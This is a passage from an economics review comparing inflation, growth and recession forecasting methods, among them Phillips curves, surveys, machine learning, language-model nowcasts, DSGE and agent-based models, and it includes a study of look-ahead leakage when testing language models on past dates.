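This lets the weight adapt when the behaviour of inflation changes. The standard deviation of lasting shocks was about 0.5 points from the mid-1950s to 1970, nearly 1.5 in the 1970s and early 1980s, and under 0.2 by 2004. A simpler way to adapt is to re-estimate a fixed weight on the latest ten years of data. Forecasting four quarters ahead, this method had an RMSE of 1.75 in the earlier period and 0.60 in the later one, close to the best forecast in both.

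A model of the same kind, which Charles Nelson and William Schwert published in 1977 using data that ended in 1971, provides an unusually clean test of this account. It forecast badly in the late 1970s, when lasting shocks were large, and very well after 1984, when they were small again. Hindsight cannot explain the later success because the model's coefficients were already in print.

Stock and Watson did not try to establish why lasting shocks shrank, though they mentioned better monetary policy as the obvious candidate. They also warned that inflation could change its behaviour again, as it later did in the surge of 2021, and that relying on any rule with fixed weights, including the naive one, would be unwise.

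### Phillips curves that bend

A Phillips curve can also look useless because economists have assumed it is a straight line. If inflation responds strongly to unemployment only in a severe slump or a very tight labour market, a line fitted to ordinary years will be almost flat.

The uneven record of the Phillips curve gives this idea some support. In their later review, Stock and Watson tested 192 forecasting methods on five measures of US inflation, using data from 1953 to early 2008. Phillips curve forecasts beat Stock and Watson's own adaptive model in some periods and lost to it in others. When the version with unemployment did well, versions with other measures of activity did well too, so the choice of measure mattered less than whether to use one. Inflation's relation to asset prices or the money supply appears even less stable, according to the NBER Reporter (2012).

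Stock and Watson also ask what a forecaster should do on learning that unemployment is about to jump by two percentage points. The average results suggest ignoring the news, but Stock and Watson suspect that most forecasters would lower their inflation forecasts, and think that doing so may well be right.

Ashley and Verbrugge found three relations between inflation and unemployment in US data. Inflation falls sharply while unemployment is rising fast. As unemployment comes down in the recovery, inflation has no connection with the unemployment gap, but a connection returns once unemployment drops below the natural rate. Using this pattern improved forecasts significantly, but only in certain episodes.

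Another possibility is that the Phillips curve flattens when inflation is low. In *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve*, Gagnon and Collins (2019) argued that the US economy had spent most of the previous 20 years on the flat part of a bent curve. By 2019 unemployment was low enough for the curve to become steep again. A bent curve implied that inflation would rise moderately over the next few years, while a flat one implied little change.

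Inflation did rise, but the episode is a poor test of Gagnon and Collins's forecast. The rise was far from moderate, and it followed a pandemic, huge government support and a jump in energy prices, none of which were part of the scenario they considered. Koch and Noureldin's comparison of countries is consistent with a steeper curve, since unexpected growth in 2021 was accompanied by much more core inflation than the pre-pandemic relation implied. However, shortages that year could have produced the same pattern.

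Since the inflation surge, economists have returned to Phillips curves that steepen in tight labour markets. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2023 that the US curve becomes steep once job vacancies outnumber unemployed workers. They fitted this curve to data that included the surge, so its good fit does not show that it could have forecast the surge.

Earlier non-linear models, including bent curves, had often fitted past data well and then failed on data not used to fit them. Stock and Watson describe a test in which Massimiliano Marcellino tried 28 non-linear models of US inflation, including neural networks, and found little or no improvement over linear ones. Some occasionally produced wildly wrong forecasts, probably because they had fitted random variation in the data. Stock and Watson conclude that nobody had found a non-linear relationship that forecasters could exploit,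 though one may exist.

### Surveys and glide paths

Professional forecasters have been harder to beat than the naive rule. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) compared survey forecasts of inflation with forecasts from three kinds of model, based on past inflation, economic activity, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The surveys were the most accurate, and for 1985 to 2002 they nearly always beat the best of the models based on past inflation. Ang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people notice a structural break sooner than a model that needs years of new data to change its coefficients.

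Faust and Wright (2013) compared a large set of old and new methods in *Forecasting Inflation* and reached the same conclusion. Survey forecasts beat the models, often by a wide margin, but a very simple formula did about as well as the surveys. The formula draws a smooth path from the survey's nowcast of inflation to its long-run forecast. If the nowcast is 4% and the long-run forecast is 2%, for example, a straight path over eight quarters lowers the forecast by 0.25 percentage points each quarter.

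The success of this glide path suggests that the surveys do better because their panels know where inflation is now, from petrol prices and other early data, and have a sensible idea of where it will settle. Their views about the quarters in between add little. Because a glide path always leads back to the long-run forecast, one made in early 2021 would have missed the surge, as the surveys did.

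The finding partly conflicts with D'Agostino and Whelan's tests, in which the US Survey of Professional Forecasters did worse from 1992 to 2001 than the average of the past four quarters. The studies cover different years and use different benchmarks, and such details can reverse the ranking when all the errors are small.

A central bank's inflation target can serve as an even simpler forecast. Diron and Mojon (2008) compared published forecasts and models with the target itself. For US core inflation from 1995 to 2007, a constant 2.0% was more accurate than the naive rule two years ahead, but not one year ahead. However, the United States had no official target in those years, and Stock and Watson note that Diron and Mojon chose the 2.0% after the fact.

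### Machine learning

Machine-learning methods are designed to use far more data than a Phillips curve can. With 100 possible predictors and a few hundred observations, ordinary regression fits noise. To avoid this, economists have tried condensing the predictors into one or two common factors, using the lasso (which sets most coefficients to exactly zero), and averaging the forecasts of many models estimated on resampled data (known as bagging).

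In an early test, Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian forecast US inflation a year ahead with 30 predictors over 1983 to 2003. A single common factor had an RMSE 20% below that of an autoregression. Stock and Watson attribute this partly to a weak benchmark and to the inclusion of 1983. In their own tests on consumer prices for 1984 to 2004, the naive rule was 12% more accurate than an autoregression. If the same held in Inoue and Kilian's data, the single factor's gain over the naive rule would be only about 9%. More elaborate methods did little better than the single factor at best. The lasso's RMSE was 3% lower than the single factor's, and the worst method's was 14% higher.

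Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler surveyed 52 studies of forecasts built from common factors. On average, these forecasts were slightly more accurate than those from small models. As of 2008, Stock and Watson judged the overall gains from methods with many predictors to be modest and unsystematic.

Marcelo Medeiros and three co-authors challenged this view in 2021, in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*. They used more than 100 monthly US series and scored forecasts for 1990 to 2015. The most accurate method was the random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment was below 5%. It then predicts the average inflation that followed the past months in the same group as the present month. The trees use different random samples of months and predictors,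 so their mistakes partly cancel.

The gains reached 30% in mean squared error, or about 16% in RMSE. The benchmarks included Stock and Watson's adaptive model, an autoregression and a no-change rule, so weak benchmarks do not explain the result.

In *How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2022), Philippe Goulet Coulombe and three co-authors varied one feature of machine learning at a time to find which ones account for such gains. Allowing for non-linear relations helped most, particularly in times of high uncertainty, financial stress and falling house prices. The old method of common factors remained the best way to condense many predictors.

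These results are more encouraging than the earlier work on bent Phillips curves, perhaps because a random forest averages over many possible bends, whereas economists used to choose one. But both tests end well before 2021. A random forest also cannot forecast inflation higher than the highest rate in its estimation data, because it predicts averages of past outcomes. A forest estimated only on data from the Great Moderation could not have predicted inflation of 8%, whatever the values of its predictors.

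### Testing models that have read the past

Two newer kinds of model come already trained. A time-series foundation model learns from a huge collection of data series from many fields and can then extend a new series without further estimation. A large language model learns from text, and a user can ask it for a forecast. Both are hard to test on past periods. If the training data include US inflation for 2022, a model's "forecast" for that year may only reproduce the figure it was trained on.

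Economists can re-estimate an ordinary model for each past date, but doing this with a large language model is too expensive. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe the alternatives in *Fake Date Tests*. Researchers can train a series of models whose training data end in successive years, but so far these are several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. They can also score only forecasts of events after a model's release, but that leaves few observations. Many studies have therefore simply instructed the model to ignore any information from after a certain date.

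Eliseev and Seleznev devised a way to check whether a model follows an instruction to ignore information from after a given date. For example, they gave a model three figures for the US economy on 15 May 2005: a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. They told it to use no information from after May 2002 except these figures, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they repeated the request but changed the stated date to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give the same forecast both times. If the forecasts differ, the model is probably using information about 2005 and 2006.

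They ran the test on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three language models that anyone can download. For each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, they collected 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with the fake one for each of three variables: the interest rate, inflation and growth. All three models failed for all three variables, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the failures, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

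The gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic, when forecasters would most like to know how good a model is. With the figures for November 2008 (growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%), all the models predicted lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the true date than under the fake one. They usually treated these figures as the start of a recession when the date given was 2008, but gave more weight to inflation when it was 2030. With the figures for May 2021, they predicted faster growth under the true date because they identified a recovery from the pandemic.

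Some of the written explanations revealed the leak. Kimi-K2 Instruct, told to use nothing from after November 2005, often cited later events, such as stress in the financial system, in its forecasts for November 2008. The leak was less obvious in DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations, which justified its gloomy forecasts for 2008 with reasoning that often looks sound. Only the comparison with the fake date casts doubt on that reasoning. References to events after the forecast date itself were rare, but Qwen3 Instruct, supposedly forecasting in August 2008, mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

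A second version of the test moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, so the model may use everything up to May 2021, including information about the pandemic, as any human forecaster would have done. The forecasts still differed between true and fake dates. Part of this difference is not cheating, but it still makes past accuracy a bad guide to the future. The model's training data includes thousands of articles about the economy of 2021 but none about the months after training ended. Web searches can supply some of the missing context, though probably not all of it.

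A model might fail the test by reacting to the date itself, even if it doesn't draw on later data. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this with a cutoff in August 2025, near the end of the models' knowledge, and future dates up to 2035. The forecasts varied somewhat. Qwen3 Instruct, for example, gave different growth forecasts for different months of the year. But in most cases this variation was much smaller than the gap between true and fake dates. The results apply to one phrasing of the request and to models that answer without extended reasoning, but they are reason enough to distrust any study that scores a language model on years covered by its training data.

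### Language models against professional forecasters

The surest remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcomes are published. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* for sixteen US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, unemployment and house sales. Four language models with access to web search produced a new nowcast every hour, from the last week of the period until the official figure came out. The figures came out between December 2025 and May 2026. The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists in the week before each release. The other benchmarks were nowcasts by regional Federal Reserve banks and an automatically chosen model that used only past values.

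To combine sixteen indicators into one score, Zhao and colleagues weighted them by their importance to the stock market. For each indicator they first estimated, from past releases, how far share prices move when the figure differs from the consensus by a given amount. They then used each model's nowcast to predict the price movement in the 35 minutes around the release. The score is

(squared errors of the consensus − squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of the two),

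where the consensus, by definition, predicts no surprise and so no movement. A score above zero means that the model did better than the consensus.

GPT-5 had the best score, +0.004, which is a tie with the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger of two Qwen3 models scored somewhat below the consensus but above the automatic benchmark, and the smaller Qwen3 model matched that benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the models were merely copying published forecasts and found no evidence that they were.

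The models' performance varied widely between indicators. They tended to beat the consensus on production and housing, where new information arrives often, and were weakest on inflation and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

Zhao and colleagues got similar results from a second measure, in which they placed an imaginary one-dollar bet on each nowcast every hour at a prediction market's prices. All four models made money on GDP, and three did better than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, though the New York Fed's did best. The Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every model on consumer prices. These returns are less reliable than they look. In one period, a single official figure settled all 1,423 of GPT-5's bets on GDP.

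The hourly nowcasts also show when a model's estimate changed. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5 raised its nowcast of annual inflation in March from about 2.7% to about 3%, and it then stayed close to the figure later published. A report of falling petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting that mentioned inflation risks both came out that day. Either could have prompted the change, but the timing alone doesn't show which did.

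In July and August 2026 the team tried two other set-ups, both built on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| One model with web search | −0.080 |
| The same with a financial analysis tool | −0.055 |
| A team of a coordinator, a researcher and a checker | +0.020 |

The financial tool made no significant difference. The team did better partly because it was more cautious. On a scale where 1 is the usual size of a surprise, the actual surprises averaged 0.62. The single model predicted surprises averaging 0.97 and got their direction right only 38% of the time, while the team predicted 0.26 and was right 54% of the time. A forecaster who is wrong about the direction as often as right makes larger errors on average by disagreeing strongly with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reconciling two independent estimates may have pulled the team's nowcasts towards the consensus.

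Six months of releases are too few to rank forecasters who are this close, especially with a score that depends on share prices, which also move for other reasons. All the models in the test date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the results may understate what language models can now do. Matching the consensus is still a respectable result, because economists have long found it very hard to beat. But the test covers only figures for a month or quarter that was ending or already over. The Bank of England also forecast inflation well at this horizon throughout the surge, and success at it is little evidence that a language model could predict a surge or a recession a year ahead.

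## Equilibrium and agent-based models tested on past data

DSGE and agent-based models contain a theory of how households and firms behave. If the theory is right, it should help a forecaster most when conditions change and past patterns are a poor guide. Economists have tested this by comparing forecasts from both kinds of model with official forecasts and with those from autoregressions and VARs.

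### How DSGE models became forecasting tools

The first DSGE models were too simple to forecast with, and economists used them mainly to study business cycles and policy. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters changed this with a model of the euro area in 2003 and one of the United States in 2007. They added features that make the economy respond more gradually to shocks. In their models, households get used to their level of consumption, firms pay a cost for changing investment quickly, and firms that cannot choose a new price adjust their old one partly in line with past inflation.

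The US model has seven kinds of shock, one for each data series, so some combination of shocks can account for any set of figures. This let Smets and Wouters estimate most of the model's parameters from the data. In their tests, its forecasts for 1990 to 2004 matched or beat those of a VAR and a BVAR. Edge and Gürkaynak recount that central bankers around the world began to take DSGE models more seriously. Staff at the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand and at the Federal Reserve tested their own models and found that the models' forecasts were competitive with official ones.

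Critics have since raised several doubts. Smets and Wouters used revised data, and Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi found that the model often fits no worse when its data series are swapped at random. Another doubt is that a model can forecast better than all its competitors and still forecast badly.

### A contest with the Federal Reserve's staff

Edge and Gürkaynak tested the Smets-Wouters model against a BVAR and the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's forecast. For each of the 104 Greenbooks from 1992 to 2004, they re-estimated both models using the data available on the day of the forecast, going back to 1965.

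The DSGE model had the lowest RMSE for growth at every horizon, and for inflation at all but very short horizons, where the Greenbook was better. Edge and Gürkaynak then fitted a line through forecasts and outcomes to see how much of the variation in outcomes each forecast accounted for.

| Share of variation accounted for (%) | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters after the current one |
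|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: DSGE | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflation: BVAR | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Inflation: Greenbook | 48 | 8 | 0 |
| Growth: DSGE | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Growth: BVAR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Growth: Greenbook | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in interest rate: DSGE | 15 | 11 | 20 |
| Change in interest rate: BVAR | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Change in interest rate: Greenbook | 96 | 50 | 2 |

When the DSGE model's inflation forecast for the next quarter rose by 1 percentage point, actual inflation was on average only 0.09 points higher. The Greenbook's forecasts for growth a year ahead explained 2% of the variation in actual growth, but this doesn't show forecasting skill, because higher forecasts went with lower growth.

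If none of the forecasts contained much information about inflation, it may seem odd that the DSGE model's errors were significantly smaller than the BVAR's. But for a forecast that is unrelated to the outcome,

mean squared error = variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts + bias².

An uninformative forecast therefore does best by staying close to the average. Suppose inflation has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An uninformative forecast with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a bias of 0.2 has an RMSE of 0.88. Another with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a bias of 0.4 has an RMSE of 1.08. The first RMSE is 19% lower, although neither forecast helps predict inflation. In his comment on the paper, Sims likewise attributes the differences in RMSE for inflation to bias and random variation in the forecasts.

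The formula also explains why a constant did about as well as the three forecasts, and often better. Edge and Gürkaynak set the constant equal to the true average for the period, so it had no bias or variance. Nobody knew that average in advance, so the constant is useful only as a benchmark for how much information the forecasts contained.

The DSGE model beat a naive rule by a significant margin for both inflation and growth at most horizons. This is compatible with Atkeson and Ohanian's finding that a naive rule beat their Phillips curves over much the same years, because the two rules differed. Theirs averaged the past four quarters, while Edge and Gürkaynak's used only the latest. Stock and Watson's estimates give the latest quarter a weight of only about a third in this period, so a rule that gave it full weight was easy to beat.

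The growth forecasts were somewhat better. The slope for the DSGE model was about 0.5 at most horizons, so its forecasts pointed in the right direction but moved about twice as much as they should have. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out either a slope of 1, as in an ideal forecast, or a slope of 0 at most horizons. A flaw in the population data may also have made the model's forecasts worse. The model forecasts output per person, and the official population series jumps sharply in quarters when a census found people whom earlier counts had missed. Edge and Gürkaynak noticed this too late to rerun their estimates.

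By their calculation, the model's typical error in forecasting inflation six quarters ahead was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate. A forecast of 2% would therefore have a 95% range of about 0.2% to 3.8%, which they call "not very useful for policymaking". Sims replied that central banks already work with ranges of this size. In October 2010, Sweden's central bank published a 90% range for inflation six quarters ahead that was about 4.8 points wide.

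Edge and Gürkaynak do not count the poor forecasts against the model, partly because successful monetary policy may make inflation unpredictable. But the contest provides no evidence that the model's theory helped anyone forecast inflation.

### Whether the theory adds to past values

DSGE models were usually compared with a seven-variable BVAR, which may have been too weak a benchmark. Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Barbara Rossi tried smaller models in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (2013). For output growth, simple autoregressions were typically the most accurate at short horizons and the DSGE model at long ones. For inflation it was the other way round. Small autoregressions and VARs could forecast better than the large BVAR, so beating the BVAR was never strong evidence for a DSGE model.

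Ray Fair asked a more direct question in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts* (2019). DSGE models rely heavily on past values, so their forecasts could be good merely because past values are informative. Fair compared them with forecasts based on past values alone, using a regression of this form:

actual change = constant + a × change forecast by the DSGE model + b × change forecast from past values + error.

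If a is positive and b is zero, the model's forecast contains all the useful information in past values and more. Fair found this pattern for real GDP across four sets of DSGE forecasts. For the GDP price index, however, past values contained information that the DSGE forecasts lacked, and the forecasts added nothing.

This fits the results of Edge and Gürkaynak, whose DSGE model had a little success forecasting growth and none forecasting inflation. The failure on inflation is awkward because the main purpose of such models is to help central banks control it.

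### The 2008 crisis and models with a financial sector

The comparison with the Greenbook ended before the financial crisis, so Edge and Gürkaynak repeated their test up to early 2010 with the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of about 50 banks, companies and consultancies. The DSGE model and the consensus made similar four-quarter-ahead forecasts for the crisis quarters. Both failed to predict the recession and then its severity.

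The consensus of professional forecasters became more accurate as each quarter approached, but the models' forecasts did not. Forecasters could follow monthly figures and policy news, while the models received only revisions to older data within a quarter. The models also predicted deeply negative interest rates, because their equations did not stop rates from falling below zero. Donald Kohn, who had recently left the Federal Reserve's board, said in the discussion of the paper that the DSGE model was not useful when policymakers needed it most.

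An obvious explanation for the failure was that the model had no financial sector. Economists had already built models with financial frictions, in which lenders charge firms a premium that rises when the firms' own wealth falls. In these models, a fall in asset prices makes credit more expensive, which reduces investment and pushes asset prices down further. Forecasters can also feed these models a daily measure of the premium, the gap between corporate and government bond yields.

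Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide tested a model of this kind in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (2015). They estimated it on data up to the third quarter of 2008. Once they added the fourth quarter's jump in financial stress, the model predicted a sharp contraction with only a modest fall in inflation, which is roughly what followed. But the recession was almost a year old by then, so the model predicted its depth, not its start. Also, although the model's equations predate the crisis, Del Negro and colleagues chose it after the crisis had shown that finance mattered.

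Financial frictions do not improve forecasts all the time. In *Dynamic Prediction Pools* (2016), Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Schorfheide compared DSGE models with and without them on US data from 1992 to 2011. The model with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones. They therefore combined the two:

combined forecast = weight × model with frictions + (1 − weight) × model without.

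Shifting the weight towards whichever model had recently forecast more accurately worked better than fixed weights. Marcin Kolasa and Michał Rubaszek, in *Forecasting Using DSGE Models with Financial Frictions* (2015), also found no consistent gain from adding financial frictions in normal times. In times of turmoil, frictions in the housing market helped more than frictions in lending to firms, so a forecaster choosing a model in 2006 would have had to know which market was going to fail.

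*DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2019) examines forecasts that New York Fed staff made at the time with the bank's DSGE model, which includes financial frictions. In the years after the Great Recession, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters, and its GDP growth forecasts were clearly more accurate than the median projection of the Federal Reserve's policymakers. The policymakers kept expecting a stronger recovery than the one that came, while the model correctly predicted slow growth. But this one episode shows little about how accurate the model would be in others.

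The same model did badly in 2022. *The New York Fed DSGE Model Forecast*, a staff post from that June, reported that the model predicted output would shrink by 0.6% in 2022 and 0.5% in 2023. The model put the chance of a hard landing, defined as output falling more than 1% below its level a year earlier in at least one of the next ten quarters, at about 80%. Neither the predicted contraction nor the hard landing happened. The Brier penalty for the 80% forecast is 0.64, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast, though a single miss does not prove that the model's probabilities are wrong. Professional forecasters were also too pessimistic that year, so the model's theory did not prevent it from making the same mistake.

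### The Bank of England's rival models

The Bank of England compared its forecasts with those of three models for 2015 to 2025, which includes the pandemic and the inflation surge. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
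| Inflation: BVAR | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: BVAR | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: COMPASS | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth: autoregression | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth: BVAR | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Wage growth: COMPASS | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

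The large gaps for current-quarter inflation and growth are due more to differences in information than in theory. Staff used surveys, monthly data and, in 2020, their knowledge of the lockdowns, none of which went into the models. For the later horizons, staff gave the BVAR and COMPASS the Bank's near-term estimates and its assumed paths for interest rates and energy prices, so these two models' results are not fully independent of the official forecast.

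The autoregression had no such help and used only past inflation, yet two and three years ahead it was as accurate as the Bank. But the Bank's typical inflation error at these horizons was more than 3 percentage points, so a ratio of 1.0 means that both were equally inaccurate. The averages also depend almost entirely on the inflation surge. On a rough calculation from the published figures, the 20 one-year-ahead forecasts made from 2015 to 2019 account for only about 3% of the Bank's total squared error for inflation. The comparison therefore mainly measures how badly each method missed the surge, and it gives very little evidence about which is best in ordinary times.

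For unemployment, the autoregression beat the Bank up to a year ahead. One reason was the furlough scheme, under which the government paid the wages of workers whom firms had sent home during the pandemic. The Bank assumed that the scheme would end on the announced date and forecast job losses as a result, but the government kept extending it. The autoregression did not include the scheme, so it did not predict those losses. The scheme does not fully explain the result, because errors were also fairly large in other periods.

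COMPASS was the only model to beat the Bank's inflation forecasts at the longer horizons, but it may have benefited from hindsight because staff improved its energy equations after the surge. All the forecasts old enough to be scored a year or more ahead were made before the Bank adopted this version in February 2025. The advantage is also small, about 0.3 points on a typical error of 3.3 points two years ahead.

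Running the original 2013 version on the same dates would show how much of the advantage comes from the redesign. Forecasts made since early 2025 will provide a cleaner test, particularly because energy prices jumped again in 2026. COMPASS's error in forecasting wages one year ahead was almost twice the Bank's. That matters because the Bank attributes much of inflation's persistence after 2022 to wage growth.

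### An agent-based model of Austria

For a long time, nobody included agent-based models in forecasting comparisons like these. Their builders usually checked whether a simulated economy produced realistic patterns, such as booms and busts or a few very large firms among many small ones. This is a weak test, because a modeller who can freely choose many rules and parameters can reproduce almost any pattern.

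In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) built the first agent-based model that could compete with standard models. It has one simulated agent for each of Austria's 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses. Firms in 62 industries sell to households, the government, foreign customers and one another. To limit their own freedom to adjust the model, the researchers took most of the parameters directly from official statistics. For example, they used tables of what each industry buys from the others to set how much steel or electricity a firm needs for each unit of output.

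A forecast starts from a simulated economy that matches the real one in a chosen quarter. Each simulated quarter then runs as follows:

1. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation with an autoregression, which they estimate again as new figures arrive.
2. The computer draws random shocks to these expectations and to exports, imports, government spending and the euro area economy.
3. Firms apply for loans and hire workers. The bank refuses loans to firms with too much debt.
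4. Firms produce, and customers look for sellers at random, with a better chance of finding large firms and cheap ones. Some firms sell out and others are left with unsold stock.
5. Everyone's accounts are updated, and firms whose debts exceed their assets go bankrupt.

A bankruptcy can spread because suppliers lose a customer, workers lose their wages, and the bank's losses reduce what it can lend to others. Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times for up to twelve quarters from each starting date and used the average as the forecast.

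They made forecasts from 39 starting dates between 2010 and 2019. The table shows the RMSE for the level of GDP, in per cent, calculated from their results. The DSGE model is an Austrian version of Smets and Wouters's. The error correction model is a VAR that also pulls the variables back towards their long-run relation to one another.

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
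| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
| Error correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |

After twelve quarters, the agent-based model and a plain autoregression both had errors 49% smaller than the VAR's, so the agent-based model's gain reflects a weak benchmark. The error correction model did better than the agent-based model at every horizon. For inflation, the agent-based model was within 2% of the autoregression throughout, while the DSGE model was usually about 10% to 15% worse.

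The model's design probably explains why it was about as accurate as the autoregression. Firms in the model plan to produce what they expect to sell, and they form that expectation with an autoregression. As long as they can find workers, materials and credit, actual growth roughly matches what they expect. The interactions between millions of agents therefore add detail to the forecast but seldom change its path unless there is a large shock.

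Few of the differences are statistically significant, and even the 49% gain over the VAR is not. The test period is less than ten years long, so it contains only three separate twelve-quarter spans. It also begins after the collapse of 2009 and ends before the pandemic, so the chains of bankruptcy that distinguish this model from the others had little chance to affect its forecasts. The test therefore cannot show whether the model would have predicted a crisis.

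Poledna and colleagues used revised data because the tables of trade between industries come out four to five years late. A forecaster in 2010 could not have set up the model as they did. They say they aimed to test how well the model fits the Austrian economy, and they leave a real-time test to later research.

In another test they gave the models the actual future path of exports, imports and government spending, which a real forecaster would have to predict. This halved the autoregression's GDP error after twelve quarters, to 1.44. The agent-based model's error was 12% lower than that, but the difference was again not significant. A large improvement was to be expected, since all three series are components of GDP.

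Unlike an autoregression for GDP, the agent-based model produces forecasts for each industry that add up to the total. Twelve quarters ahead, its error was 10% lower than a ten-sector VAR's in construction but almost four times as large in real estate. Poledna and colleagues attribute the real estate result to the way statisticians estimate the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which has little to do with the behaviour in the model.

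### Tests on 38 countries

Testing a model on one small country gives few chances to show that it forecasts better than others. A team at the Bank of Canada adapted the Austrian model to Canada, and *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) then extended the approach to all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The extended model adds a housing market, more detailed lending, and households that differ realistically in age, income and wealth. Each simulated agent stands for 1,000 real ones to keep the computation manageable.

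They also changed how firms plan. In the Austrian model, a firm that lacked workers or materials in the past limits its production target, which holds back growth. In the new one, firms can aim higher than their current resources allow. How much higher depends on parameters that Wiese and colleagues estimated for each country from data for 1990 to early 2013. They ran the model many times with different parameter values and trained a neural network to infer those values from the simulated growth rates. They then gave the network each country's actual growth rates, and it returned the most plausible values.

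Wiese and colleagues forecast GDP, inflation, household consumption, government consumption and investment up to three years ahead from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017. The new model was more accurate overall than an autoregression and the model of Poledna and colleagues, which it beat in 33 of the 38 countries. Wiese and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data were under each model before its parameters were fitted. About 65% of these favoured the new model over the older one.

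This is better evidence than the Austrian test, but the results for the 38 countries and 20 dates are not independent, because the three-year forecasts overlap and rich countries tend to grow and slow down together. Wiese and colleagues also chose which seven parameters to estimate by how much they seemed to improve the forecasts. If they used results from the test period to make that choice, the test was not fully out of sample.

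Another problem is how the forecasts were scored. The reported score is the median RMSE of 1,000 simulated paths, rather than the RMSE of their average. Suppose growth turns out at 2%. If half of one model's paths predict 1% and half predict 3%, their average is exactly right, but every path has an error of 1 point. A model whose paths all predict 1.5% gets a better score, even though its average forecast is worse. Models with little random variation do better on this score, whether or not the economy itself varies little.

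Wiese and colleagues then took medians again across dates and countries, because outliers have little effect on a median. This is a drawback in a test of recession forecasting, since recessions are the outliers. Only the forecasts that started in 2017 extended into the pandemic, and a model could have missed it completely in all of them with almost no effect on its median error.

Estimation also removed some of the detail that is supposed to distinguish an agent-based model. Wiese and colleagues included switches that let each firm adjust its prices to its own costs and to demand for its own products. In all 38 countries, the version that forecast best on data up to 2013 had these switches off, so every firm raised its prices in line with a forecast of general inflation. That works well when inflation is low and steady. But in 2021 and 2022 firms passed on higher costs unusually fast, and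 a model in which firms don't respond to their own costs would probably have missed much of the surge in inflation.

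## Warning signals for recessions and financial crises

To estimate how likely a recession is, it may be enough to find an indicator that behaved distinctively before past recessions and calculate how often a recession followed, without modeling the whole economy. The best of these signals come from bond markets and lending. Some have predicted recessions a year ahead better than professional forecasters, whose recession probabilities contain almost no information that far ahead.

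### Why the yield curve inverts

The yield curve shows the interest rate on government debt for each length of loan. Lenders usually get a higher rate for tying up their money for longer, so the curve normally slopes upwards. Economists summarise it with the term spread, most often the rate on ten-year US government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills. The curve is called inverted when the spread is negative.

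Chinn and Ferrara (2024), in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables*, set out why an inversion might precede a recession. An investor can lend for ten years, or lend for three months and keep renewing the loan. The ten-year rate should therefore be close to what investors expect from renewing, plus some compensation for the extra risk:

ten-year rate = average expected short rate over ten years + term premium.

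Suppose the short rate is 5%, investors expect it to average 3.5% over the next ten years, and the term premium is 0.5 percentage points. The ten-year rate is then 4% and the spread is −1 percentage point. Investors who foresee a downturn expect lower short rates, because households and firms borrow less in a downturn and the central bank usually cuts its rate. The central bank may also cause the downturn. When it raises the short rate to slow the economy, the spread narrows at once and the slowdown follows later.

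### From a spread to a probability

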